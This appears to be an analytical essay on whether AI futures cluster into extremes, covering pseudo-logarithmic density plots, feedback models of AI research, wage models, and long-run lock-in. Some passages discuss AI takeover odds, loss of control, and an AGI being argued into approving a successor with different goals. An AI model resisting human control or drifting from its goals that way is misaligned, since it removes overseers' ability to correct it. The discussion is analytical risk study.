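All these curves assume that the future's value can't fall below 0. In *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, the forum writer OscarD draws densities for the total value of the future that include negative values, which represent futures where suffering outweighs everything good. An ordinary linear or logarithmic axis can't clearly show values that span many powers of ten and both signs, so OscarD uses a pseudo-logarithmic axis, which behaves like a logarithm far from zero but passes smoothly through zero to negative values. In one simple version, values of 0, 9, 99 and 999 go at positions 0, 1, 2 and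 3, and −999 goes at −3.

OscarD draws three densities and matches each to a priority:

- If very bad futures have a significant chance, preventing them or making them less bad is very valuable, however likely extinction is compared with a good future.
- If bad futures are very unlikely but good ones vary enormously, it may be best to turn moderately good futures into astronomically good ones.
- If near-term extinction and a moderately good future are both likely, and nothing astronomical can happen in either direction, preventing extinction matters most.

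Only the third shape comes close to having two clusters, and its upper cluster is well short of utopia. OscarD has found no particularly strong arguments for any of the shapes and suspects people mostly rely on intuition.

Distances on such an axis are easy to misread. Moving 1% of the probability from a value of 0 to a value of 999 adds about 10 to the expected value. Moving it from 999 to 999,999 adds about 10,000, although the two moves look equally long.

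The choice of axis can also create peaks. Suppose the value of the future follows a bell curve with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000. On an ordinary axis, the curve has one hump, highest at zero. On the simple pseudo-logarithmic axis above, it has two, near +1,000 and −1,000, with a deep valley at zero. A reader would naturally read the second graph as a forecast that the future will be either very good or very bad, with little in between. But the chance of a value between −99 and 99 is about 8% on both graphs.

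### What stretching the axis can and cannot change

The height of a probability density is probability per unit of length along the axis, so it changes when the units do. Stretching some parts of the axis more than others can flatten existing peaks and create new ones, just as unevenly stretching a rubber strip covered in sand thins the sand most where the strip stretches most. The probability between two named outcomes stays the same, like the amount of sand between two ink lines drawn across the strip.

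The shape of Beta(0.5, 0.5) depends on the axis. Plotted against the probability q, it is a U. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) notes that it is flat when plotted against arcsin(2q − 1), which stretches the ends somewhat. Plotted against log-odds, it has a single hump. On all three axes, 59% of the probability lies between q = 0.1 and q = 0.9.

This largely settles the forum dispute about the poll on AI doom. The original writer had argued that small disagreements would produce a single bell curve, so two strong peaks must mean that people estimate the risk by fundamentally different methods. The commenter who preferred log-odds thought the answers roughly fitted one bell curve on that scale, centered on a probability of doom of about 8%, with a standard deviation of about 5 in log-odds. That curve has two peaks on the ordinary percentage scale, so the two descriptions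 of the shape are compatible. On either scale, it puts about 52% of respondents below a 10% chance of doom, 30% between 10% and 90%, and 17% above 90%.

The original writer therefore can't infer from the two peaks that people used different methods, because one broad bell curve can also produce two peaks. But the commenter's single curve doesn't show that everyone used the same method either, since two methods whose typical answers were less than 2σ apart would produce only one peak. It is also doubtful that log-odds are the one natural scale for probabilities, because statisticians disagree about whether a flat curve on the plain, arcsine or log-odds axis is the right way to express ignorance of a probability.

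Stretching the axis can't spread out probability assigned to a single point. If a forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance and represents it as a single point on her axis, that point holds 10% however she stretches the axis and however the other 90% is distributed.

### Naming the middle

The peaks in a distribution depend on the axis used to measure outcomes, and a peak may contain very little probability. A forecaster who claims that AI futures fall into two clusters should therefore describe the outcomes between them in factual terms, with a date, and give their probability.

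For example, someone who expects either catastrophe or something like utopia could define three regions for the year 2150. In the bottom region, fewer than a billion people are alive. In the other two, at least a billion are alive. Less than 1% of them live on less than a typical Swiss household does today in the top region, and 1% or more do in the middle region. If she gives the middle region a probability of 5%, she does expect two clusters, or perhaps just one if nearly all the remaining probability is at one end. But if she gives it 60%, then whatever her graph looks like, she doesn't expect two clusters.

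Swiss incomes for nearly everyone may seem a low threshold for utopia, and a higher threshold would make the middle region larger. People who think that most of the possible value lies in a few extraordinary futures will want a much higher threshold, for moral reasons. They can still agree with everyone else on the probability of the region as defined, because the definition uses only population and income.

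The forecaster has to choose the middle region before she works out its probability, because otherwise she can shrink it until it contains little. In the S-curve example with σ = 3, outcomes between 0.45 and 0.55 have a probability of 5%, while those between 0.1 and 0.9 have 54%. Forecaster C from the first section puts 14 futures in 100 between scores of 40 and 60, but 64 between 20 and 80. The wider region is the relevant one for the claim that the future will be close to worthless or close to perfect. C clearly disagrees with that claim, while Forecaster A, who puts 10 futures in 100 between 20 and 80, agrees with it.

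How little probability the middle must hold for the clusters to count as separate is a matter of judgment. A flat distribution puts 80% of its probability between 0.1 and 0.9, so a distribution with 54% there has less in the middle than a flat one but is still far from having a gap. It seems better to give the number than to argue about whether to call the result a "cluster", and forecasters who can't agree on an axis can still compare their numbers.

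## Feedback and tipping points in AI research and the economy

A forecaster may give intermediate outcomes very little probability because she thinks the world can't stay in such a state for long. The usual argument is about feedback, since progress might either run away or stall once AI does the research that produces better AI. Scott Alexander writes in *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, that nobody knows what happens when there is far more AI talent than computing power, and that progress could "fizzle out completely" or "go vertical".

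This resembles a tipping point, but the simplest models of AI research have only a few of the properties of a system with a true one.

### A fork with two resting places

A standard equation for a fork is

dx/dt = h + rx − x³

Here x is the state of the system and dx/dt is how fast it changes. Suppose, for illustration, that x measures how automated a country's economy is, with negative numbers for a mostly human economy and positive numbers for a mostly automated one. Then h is an outside push towards automation, such as cheap chips. The term rx is the feedback. If r is positive, an economy that leans one way tends to move further that way, perhaps because companies find it easier to automate when their suppliers already have. The −x³ term keeps x from growing without limit in either direction.

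The system rests when dx/dt is zero, which happens where x³ − rx = h. If r is zero or negative, the left side always rises with x, so it equals h at exactly one point. That point is an attractor, because x falls when it is above that point and rises when it is below. If r is positive, the left side rises to a local maximum of 2(r/3)^(3/2) at x = −√(r/3), falls to a local minimum of −2(r/3)^(3/2) at x = √(r/3), and then rises again. If h is between those two values, the system has three resting points. The outer two are attractors, and the middle one is unstable. So there are two attractors exactly when r > 0 and |h| < 2(r/3)^(3/2).

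With r = 3, the limit on |h| is 2. At h = 1, the attractors are at about −1.53 and 1.88, and the ridge at −0.35 separates their basins. A country that starts at −0.34 therefore becomes mostly automated, while one that starts at −0.36 stays mostly human. If chips then get cheaper and h rises to 2, the lower attractor and the ridge meet at x = −1 and disappear, which is a bifurcation in the strict sense. A country that was at the lower attractor then moves up to x = 2, and it won't return unless chips become expensive enough to bring h down to −2.

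Without the feedback (r = 0), there is no tipping point. The resting point is the cube root of h, so raising h from 1 to 2 only moves it from 1 to about 1.26.

Random shocks make the two outcomes less distinct. With r = 3 and h = 0, the attractors are at about ±1.73. If the total of the shocks over one unit of time has a standard deviation of 1, the system spends about 5% of its time between −1 and 1 in the long run. If the standard deviation is 3, it spends about 31% of its time there. The density still has two peaks in the same places, but they are only about 1.65 times as high as the lowest point between them, compared with 90 times when the standard deviation is 1.

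Even if each country tips towards one of two outcomes, differences between countries can completely hide that split in the world as a whole. Suppose that each of 100 countries independently has an even chance of ending up mostly human or mostly automated. There is about a 96% chance that between 40 and 60 of them will be mostly automated, and the distribution of that number has a single peak at 50. The same goes for firms in an industry. This averaging fails if one country's choice can kill everyone. It also fails if countries copy or compete with one another, because then they tend to tip together.

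### When AI does the research

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how little computing power it takes to reach a given level of ability. Suppose AIs do all the research, and the number of chips stays the same. Software then grows at a proportional rate that depends on its own level:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(s−1)

The letter s stands for the return to research effort. If research effort grows by 1% a year for a long time and software efficiency then grows by s% a year, the return is s. (The general formula multiplies the exponent by another positive constant, which affects how quickly growth speeds up or slows down, but not which of the two happens.)

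If s is above 1, better software makes growth faster. If s is below 1, growth slows even though the researchers are improving, because each improvement is so much harder to find than the last. Each doubling takes 2^(1−s) times as long as the one before, which is 15% longer at s = 0.8 and 13% shorter at s = 1.2. T is the time the first doubling takes.

| Return to research, s | Doublings after 3T | After 5T | After 7T | Time for ten doublings |
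|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 5.1 | 20T |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10T |
| 1.2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 17.1 | 5.8T |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. They take 10.3T at s = 0.99 and 9.7T at s = 1.01, so the time needed for this gain changes only slightly as s passes 1.

The threshold is sharp only in the unlimited long run. At s = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that they add up to just 7.7T, and the equation gives infinite efficiency by then. At s = 1.01, reaching infinity takes about 145T. At s = 0.99, efficiency doubles about 100 times in that time. Those doublings would improve efficiency by a factor of about 10^30, and real software would presumably have hit some limit long before.

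Passing s = 1 is a kind of bifurcation. If g is the growth rate, then dg/dt = (s−1)g², so zero growth is stable when s < 1 and unstable when s > 1. But there is no value of s at which the starting point determines whether the world ends up slow or fast, so the model has no tipping point of that kind. The outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is largely an open question in computer science.

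Below the threshold, software in this model keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly, so it eventually reaches any fixed ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 20 doublings, or about a million times today's efficiency. If the first doubling takes a year and s stays constant, software reaches the ceiling in about seven years at s = 1.2 and in about a century at s = 0.8. That difference would matter a great deal to people, but it is a difference in timing, and the date varies continuously with s.

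A forecaster who is unsure about s can still forecast two clusters. Suppose her probabilities for s form a bell curve around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Her forecast for software after 5T then has a single peak with a long upper tail. If the standard deviation is 0.3, she gives about a 14% chance to values of s above 1.32, for which the equation reaches infinity before 5T. In practice, software in those futures would stop at some ceiling, forming a second cluster. At a later date, more of the slower futures would have reached the ceiling too.

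### How big an explosion?

In *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that the feedback loop could keep accelerating AI progress without any more chips. They think evidence from past AI research suggests that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Training an AI from scratch takes months, and testing an idea often takes a lot of computing power, but they think researchers could find ways around both bottlenecks.

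Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated this with three uncertain inputs. They estimated that software progress becomes 2 to 32 times faster when AI first takes over the research, that the return to research is between 0.4 and 3.6, and that software can improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten before it reaches its limits. They concluded that there is about a 60% chance of more than three years' worth of AI progress, at recent rates, in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years' worth.

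The returns they considered lie on both sides of the threshold. If we spread them evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 42% are below 1. But many of the results fall between a fizzle and an explosion. By subtraction, there is about a 40% chance of three years' worth of progress or less, a 40% chance of three to ten years' worth, and a 20% chance of more than ten. These three ranges are too wide to rule out two peaks. A large initial speed-up can produce a lot of progress even if growth then slows, and a low ceiling can stop an accelerating loop early.

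The ceiling is also the weakest part of the simulation. One of the authors agreed, in reply to a reader's comment, that the uncertainty about the ceiling is much larger than the range used in the simulation, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

AI can also create feedback loops by designing better chips and helping build more of them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance of sustained acceleration at about 50% for the software loop, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Loops can also reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In its simple simulation, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors leads to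 infinite growth within six years. So a return below 1 in software alone wouldn't rule out an explosion.

### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether AI progress would already keep accelerating without more human researchers or chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale.

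They note that software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, which suggests a return of about 1. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, raising it by roughly 15% per point.

The best available evidence on the actual figure comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In 2026, its engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by about 48%, well short of doubling it. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely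 an overestimate. A twofold gain would be about 4% per point.

So they judge that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger. This judgment could easily be wrong in either direction. The 9% is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent rate would be about 19%, which is above the threshold. The threshold depends on the estimate that software efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of tenfold a year. If efficiency grows tenfold while research effort still only triples, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so 9% would be enough to sustain the feedback.

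*Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), a note two of the authors wrote for METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, calls the calibration "very loose". They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

More recent figures show that AI researchers are using AI much more. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rises from nearly nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Neither figure measures the feedback, because a company can spend much more on agents without getting much more research out of them.

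A test by METR suggests that this is a real possibility. METR had six AI models try to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which human enthusiasts compete. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that each 1% of extra speed costs about $2,500 of human work. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but can pick only the low-hanging fruit. However, the agents started from a program that people had already improved many times, so most of the easy improvements had already been made.

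### Spurts that stop

The return to research can cross the threshold in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to be better at some parts of research than others, which could produce temporary spurts of growth.

Suppose training an AI takes two steps, each of which uses half the computing power, and AI research can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total computing power needed to 55% of what it was, which makes the whole process about 1.8 times as efficient. Making the step infinitely efficient would only double the efficiency of the whole. Progress on that step may therefore accelerate for years while overall progress comes to a halt. Rapid progress can also end when one part reaches a natural limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

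Some improvements may also depend on having more chips. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that better algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones, and give an extreme example in which better algorithms stop helping altogether unless computing power grows too. But they point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because they were doing large runs. If chips became scarce, researchers or their AIs would look for other kinds of algorithms.

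Politics can also end a spurt. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data center projects in the US.

The size of a spurt depends on how much of the work AI can improve, how far each part is from its limit, and how many chips there are. All of these can take intermediate values, so if spurts are common, progress could stop at many points between a fizzle and an explosion. One stall could be much longer than the rest, for example if AI needed human judgment for one essential step. Futures would then cluster at that point, in the middle of the range.

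### Why wages might rise or collapse

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model wages, which we can't infer from growth in software. They break all human work into tiny tasks and rank them by complexity, measured roughly by how much computing power a machine needs to do each one. Machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, as one might expect because the human brain has finite computing power, machines eventually do all of them. If there is no maximum, some tasks always remain for people.

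Wages are high in this model as long as labor is scarce. The economy needs every task, so when machines do many of them cheaply, the remaining human tasks become more valuable. But as machines take over more tasks, the same number of workers crowd into fewer human-only ones, until some have to compete with machines. Everybody's wage then falls to what a machine earns. With the amount of capital that Korinek and Suh start from, this happens when machines can do 82% of tasks. Building more machines postpones the fall, because the human tasks then become the bottleneck again. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation.

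They simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines can do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Output and wages rise by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Wages rise a little, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long tail of tasks remains | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

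In the collapse, wages fall to about 36% of their initial level, while output in the AGI scenarios grows by 18% a year in the long run.

Wages can collapse permanently even if the complexity of human tasks is unlimited, provided that automation is fast enough. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, the critical speed is 18% of the remaining human tasks each year. Below 9%, faster automation increases wage growth, and wages grow in the long run at twice the rate of automation. Between 9% and 18%, wages still grow, but faster automation slows their growth.

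The long-run growth rate of wages changes smoothly with the speed of automation, with no jump at the threshold. When the speed is 17.9%, wages grow by 0.2% a year in the long run, while at 18.1%, they stop growing. Wages in the two cases eventually end up far apart, but few workers would notice the difference in a lifetime.

Several other assumptions can change the result:

- If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall to the return on capital even in the business-as-usual scenario. When that fixed resource earns 10% of all income, wages peak after about 10 years.
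- If society keeps enough jobs for people on principle, such as priests and judges, wages can keep growing even after machines could do everything.
- If workers have different skills, a shrinking group of superstars can earn more and more while most people's labor loses its value.

Improvements in technology can also bring wages back after a collapse. In the collapsed economy, the wage is proportional to the general level of technology, which the four simulations hold fixed. If technology then improved by 10% a year, wages would regain their starting level in about 11 years. At 2% a year, it would take about 52 years. The length of a collapse would therefore depend on the rate of improvement, which can vary continuously.

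Trammell and Korinek reach a similarly open conclusion in their survey of economic models. Fully automating production would greatly raise growth and lower the share of income that goes to workers. Wages could rise or fall, because they equal that shrinking share multiplied by rapidly growing output.

### From growth to people's lives

Even if growth does split into distinct paths and the world takes the fast one, we still need to ask how that would affect income, power and safety.

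The effects might not reach most people quickly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. The narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones. We might get remarkable new materials and solutions to old mathematical problems while messier kinds of work change slowly.

If the gains do spread, people's incomes will depend on wages and on who receives the income from the machines. Korinek and Suh's model has one representative household that owns everything, so it doesn't show how the gains are divided. Suppose a country produces $1 million per person per year, of which wages are only $20,000. If a few people own all the machines, most people live on $20,000. If the government distributes 5% of the income from capital equally, everyone has at least $69,000. At 20%, the minimum is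 $216,000, and at 100%, everyone gets $1 million. Growth and wages are identical in all four cases. The percentage depends on taxes, ownership and politics, and nothing in the research loop forces it to 0% or 100%.

Power is a harder case because acceleration can magnify small leads. Suppose two companies follow the same growth path, but one trails the other by a quarter of the first doubling time, T. After 7T, the leader's software is about 1.1 times as efficient as the follower's at s = 0.8, but about 4.4 times as efficient at s = 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues worry about such gaps between firms and between countries.

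But the type of acceleration also affects how concentrated power becomes. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) argue in *Three types of intelligence explosion* that an explosion in software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while one that also needed better chips and more factories would spread it over many countries and industries. A lead in software may not become political power, because the follower may copy the leader's work, the leader may sell it to everyone, or a government may take control of it.

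Faster progress would also leave less time to make AI safe. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* expects that AI capable of building itself could do enormous good in science and medicine, but might also raise the risk of people losing control. This is a good reason to think that outcomes depend on speed. It doesn't follow that each speed has its own outcome. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover is 40% on the fast path and 20% on the slow one. Then learning which path we are on tells us something important, but most fast futures still avoid a takeover and a fifth of slow ones don't. (A takeover may be irreversible, but that is a separate reason to expect distinct end states.)

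Alexander forecasts speed and safety separately. He says the feedback loop could fizzle or lead to explosive growth, and he spreads his probabilities over a wide range of speeds. He gives a 25% chance that it will take less than 2 years to get from AGI to an AI that could pack a century of technological progress into one year, a 50% chance that it will take less than 10, and a 75% chance that it will take less than 50. On safety, he sees a 20% chance that the first AIs too powerful for people to stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they don't, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently limits humanity's potential, for a combined 44%. He also thinks a really good safety team with years to work would lower the chance of disaster by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre, hurried one.

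Alexander thinks that even if someone used AI to become a dictator, things would probably still go fine in most cases, because a ruler who is completely secure and has plenty of everything has little reason to be brutal. That seems optimistic, since such a ruler would also have little reason to listen to anyone. Someone who expects the dictator to be cruel could still accept all of Alexander's forecasts about the speed of AI.

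## Whether long time spans leave only a few end states

Even if AI could lead to many different levels of income or human control, most of them might not last. Governments fall and economies change, but extinction is permanent, so perhaps only the permanent outcomes will be left if we look far enough ahead. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, makes an argument of this kind, in which AI is one of several technologies that could transform human life. He sorts long-run futures into four families:

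- extinction: humanity dies out and nothing replaces it;
- recurrent collapse: civilization falls and recovers, over and over, without end;
- plateau: technology levels off, at or somewhat above today's level, and the human condition stays much the same;
- posthumanity: the human condition changes radically.

Bostrom calls a society posthuman if it meets at least one of several conditions, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or rare psychological suffering. He argues that recurrent collapse and plateau need special conditions to last, so they become less likely the further ahead we look.

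### Why a cycle or a plateau might end

Every collapse in history has been local, and other societies carried on. For a global civilization to collapse and rebuild forever, the cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilization, including those that saw it coming and tried to prevent it, but never strong enough to kill everybody. Bostrom thinks this would take a very finely adjusted mechanism. Without one, the cycle eventually ends. If each rebuilt civilization had a 10% chance of either dying out or becoming stable, the chance that the cycle was still going after 20 rounds would be about 12%.

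A permanent plateau near today's level would mean that growth stops soon after the fastest change in recorded history. If the world economy instead kept growing as it had in the half century before Bostrom wrote, it would be almost 50 times larger by 2100. He considers three reasons why technology might level off later:

- Physical laws might forbid a posthuman condition, but they don't seem to.
- The technology might be too difficult. If the difficulty is only a long series of feasible steps, it causes a delay rather than a permanent stop. A permanent stop would need some barrier that blocks biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI alike.
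- People might decide to stop. Every country and every underground group would then have to comply, for tens of thousands of years or more.

Bostrom adds that the means of enforcing such a decision, like mind control or total surveillance, might change life so much that the result would count as posthuman. This seems partly a matter of labels. If people farmed, married and died at 80 while machines quietly prevented anyone from inventing anything, they might consider their world a plateau. Calling it posthuman would lower the probability we assign to the plateau family without changing what we expect to happen.

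Bostrom grants that a plateau could last longer than a cycle of collapses, since a very stable political system might deliberately preserve the status quo. In a shorter paper with the same title, he explains why this would be easier under a singleton, a world order with only one independent agent at the top. In the past, a country that stopped growing would eventually face stronger neighbors that could invade it or force it to reform. A singleton has no neighbors, and surveillance might protect it from revolt.

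Posthumanity is also a much less definite outcome than extinction. Its list of conditions includes five specific ones, which can hold in 31 combinations. A trillion people who live much as we do would qualify, and so would a small population of uploaded minds with complete control over what they perceive. Even if all the probability ended up in extinction and posthumanity, posthumanity would cover a very wide range of futures.

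### A chain with two exits

Suppose that in each century, an unsettled civilization has a 1% chance of going extinct and a 2% chance of lock-in. Suppose also that neither can be undone, which makes both absorbing states. The probability that the civilization is still unsettled after n centuries is 0.97^n, which approaches zero as n grows.

| Centuries | Unsettled | Extinct | Locked in |
|---|---|---|---|
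| 1 | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| 10 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 17.5% |
| 50 | 21.8% | 26.1% | 52.1% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 31.7% | 63.5% |
| 200 | 0.2% | 33.3% | 66.5% |

In the long run, the probability of extinction is one third and the probability of lock-in is two thirds, because lock-in is twice as likely as extinction in every century. If both chances were ten times smaller, the final probabilities would be the same, but there would be about a 97% chance that neither had happened after ten centuries. So two forecasters can agree on the probability of each end state but disagree about whether anyone alive today, or their great-grandchildren, will see one. AI could make an end state arrive sooner. If it made both chances ten times larger for a single century, the chance of reaching an end state in that century would be 30% instead of 3%.

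The chance of leaving a temporary state needn't stay constant, though, and Bostrom's argument holds only if it doesn't fall towards zero too quickly. He also gives reasons why the risk of extinction might fall. Superintelligent planning could make civilization safer, colonies around other stars could survive a disaster on Earth, and once people have developed all the dangerous technologies, any that were going to destroy us would already have done so.

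How quickly the chances fall makes a big difference. If the combined 3% chance falls by a hundredth of its value each century, civilization has about a 5% chance of never settling, compared with about 74% if it falls by a tenth. In general, the chance of never settling is above zero exactly when the chances for all future centuries add up to a finite total (assuming no century makes settling certain). A civilization that learned to avoid both extinction and lock-in could therefore keep its options open indefinitely.

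The other assumption is that both end states are permanent. This is safe for extinction, since even if another intelligent species evolved on Earth, its history wouldn't be humanity's future. But Bostrom allows that a posthuman civilization might return to a human condition, though he thinks the yearly chance of that could also decline. Suppose that lock-in has a 0.5% chance of breaking each century, which would return civilization to the unsettled state. After 100 centuries, the probabilities are 12% for unsettled, 52% for locked in and 36% for extinct, which isn't very different from the table. But after 1,000 centuries, the probability of extinction is about 84%, and it eventually approaches 100%, because civilization can leave lock-in but not extinction.

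### How an outcome could become permanent

Constitutions now depend on people to enforce them, and people die, change their minds and have children who disagree with them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an AGI could maintain a constitution indefinitely. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill describes how this could work. Decision-makers would set up an institution and train an AGI to understand the institution's constitution and aim to enforce it. They would give the AGI the power to enforce it, and store copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) in several places. They could then reload the original version to check that later versions haven't drifted.

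Copies protect well against ordinary accidents. Suppose each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of being destroyed each century, and the AGI replaces any losses at the end of the century. The chance of losing all five in one century is one in 10 billion. But exact copies share their flaws. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance per century that something disables or corrupts them all, the arrangement has an even chance of ending within about 700,000 years, however many copies there are.

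MacAskill and Assadi, writing for Forethought, describe another way values and forms of government could last, one that doesn't require a single constitution for everybody. Once settling space becomes practical, different groups may divide it up. A group that holds a star system might be able to defend it against a much richer attacker, because stars are far apart and it is hard to hit a specific target across light-years. The defenders could also create protective clouds of dust, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wants. If so, the first settlers could keep their territory, values and forms of government indefinitely.

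They consider lock-in this century reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction. MacAskill says elsewhere that he is not very confident that events of this kind will happen. His caution seems right, because the argument that star systems could be defended depends on guesses about weapons nobody has built. The argument that AGI could enforce lock-in also assumes that people can reliably give an AGI a goal and that the goal will stay the same, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

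### How many locked-in states there are

Neither mechanism makes the number of outcomes small. An AGI that could forever enforce a constitution giving machines 40% of the seats in parliament could presumably also enforce one giving them 41%. If two groups divide the reachable stars, the larger group might hold 51% of them, 90%, or anything in between.

The chain has only one locked-in state because we chose to draw it that way. We could replace that state with a thousand different constitutions, each with a 0.002% chance per century of being locked in. Every number in the table would stay the same, but each constitution would end up with only about 0.07% of the probability. Or suppose that lock-in freezes the share of important decisions that people make, and that this share is equally likely to be anything from none to all when that happens. In the long run, extinction then has a probability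 of one third, and the other two thirds is spread evenly over the whole range of shares.

This kind of lock-in preserves differences between starting points, whereas an attractor with a wide basin erases them. So a forecaster who expects lock-in soon should expect the final outcomes to be about as varied as the arrangements that could exist when it happens.

Something else would have to make the final outcomes few, possibly the concentration of power. Societies have grown from tribes to empires and partial forms of global governance, and if the trend continues, there may eventually be just one power. But a single power could still adopt any of a vast number of constitutions.

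Competition is a more plausible reason to expect only a few end states, because it can make survivors resemble one another. If the groups that expand fastest get most of the stars, most of the future will belong to groups that are good at expanding. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that such forces could make one kind of society inevitable, partly because future people will probably understand them and could coordinate to prevent that outcome. The pressure would also be weaker if territory were easy to defend, since a group that can't lose its stars has less need to copy its neighbors. Competition for territory might therefore lead groups to expand in similar ways while still allowing them to live differently.

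Bostrom's shorter paper suggests that, from the outside, civilization might be a sphere of technology growing in all directions at a good fraction of the speed of light, which would be simple and easy to predict. The kinds of lives inside it, if any, would depend on initial conditions and on how the civilization developed.

Technology might converge too. Bostrom's *Technological Completion Conjecture* is that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology can provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a box. Where we pour determines which corners fill first, but the whole box fills if we keep pouring. Even if this is right, two civilizations with the same capabilities could still use them for different things.

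### Objections to lasting lock-in

Persistence skepticism, as MacAskill and Assadi call it, is the view that only the extinction of human-originating civilization has lasting effects. On this view, the expected effects of world wars, global dictatorships and changes in values all eventually fade. Even an AI takeover that killed every human would not count as the extinction of human-originating civilization if the AIs carried on, so its expected effects would fade too.

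In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill accepts that an answer to this objection must identify path-dependent effects that last about as long as extinction. He suggests that which country becomes dominant this century could have such effects. To show how even a short reign might matter, MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who holds power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and gets AGI before they are over. If AGI had come a century later, his rule would have ended like any other.

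Persistence skepticism also doesn't imply that surviving civilizations end up alike. If we move one card in a deck and then shuffle thoroughly, the move doesn't change the odds of any final order, but the deck can still end up in any order. Similarly, a war might have no predictable effect on the world a million years later, even though that world could take many forms. For survivors to end up in one state, their differences would have to shrink, as they do in a wide basin, and effects can become unpredictable without that happening.

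An AGI could also keep its goal but act differently because its beliefs or concepts change. Suppose a constitution protects "persons", and a thousand years later somebody builds a new kind of digital mind. The AGI has to decide whether that mind counts as a person. We could reload the original version of the AGI to see how it would answer, but its answer might depend on who explains the new case and in what order. A clever argument could also exploit a flaw in the AGI's reasoning and persuade it to approve a successor with different goals. The original might have the same flaw and so approve the successor too.

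The AGI's designers could forbid it to reconsider basic questions, but it would still need a way to tell dangerous reasoning from the ordinary reasoning its job requires. A narrower constitution would be easier to preserve, because "No one may replace the ruling council" leaves less room for interpretation than "maximize happiness". But it would also fix less of the future. The council might stay locked in power for a hundred million years while most of what people care about, including incomes, customs and population size, keeps changing.

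Chance could break lock-in as well. An official might act out of character, or a fault might strike at an unlucky moment. Designers could make such a break very unlikely by adding safeguards that would all have to fail together, but they could not make it impossible. Over long enough periods, even tiny chances add up. To have a 50% chance of lasting a billion years, a system can have at most about a 1 in 14 million risk of breaking per century.

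The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth's civilization couldn't last forever, because it would face competition from expanding alien civilizations in roughly a billion years. If his estimate is right, this is a fair objection to claims that such a power could be permanent. It matters less for most forecasts, because a billion years is about 5,000 times as long as our species has existed. If star systems are easy to defend, the aliens also might not be able to take them.

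The objections do make it hard to treat lock-in as a true absorbing state. A state that lasts a million years is effectively permanent in a forecast about the year 10,000, but it may give way to other states before the end of time.

### A slow path to an irreversible end

In the chain, civilization passes from unsettled to locked in or extinct in one step, but that step can stand for a slow process as well as a sudden war or a coup by machines. *The Future of Human Evolution*, another paper by Bostrom, sets sudden cataclysms aside and explores how evolution could keep producing greater complexity while everything we value disappears.

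Kulveit and colleagues raised a similar concern about AI in 2025. They argued that people could gradually lose their influence as AI replaces them in the roles that now give them some say over how society runs. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes between decisive AI risks, in which one overwhelming event causes the catastrophe, and accumulative ones, in which smaller harms build up until the damage is irreversible.

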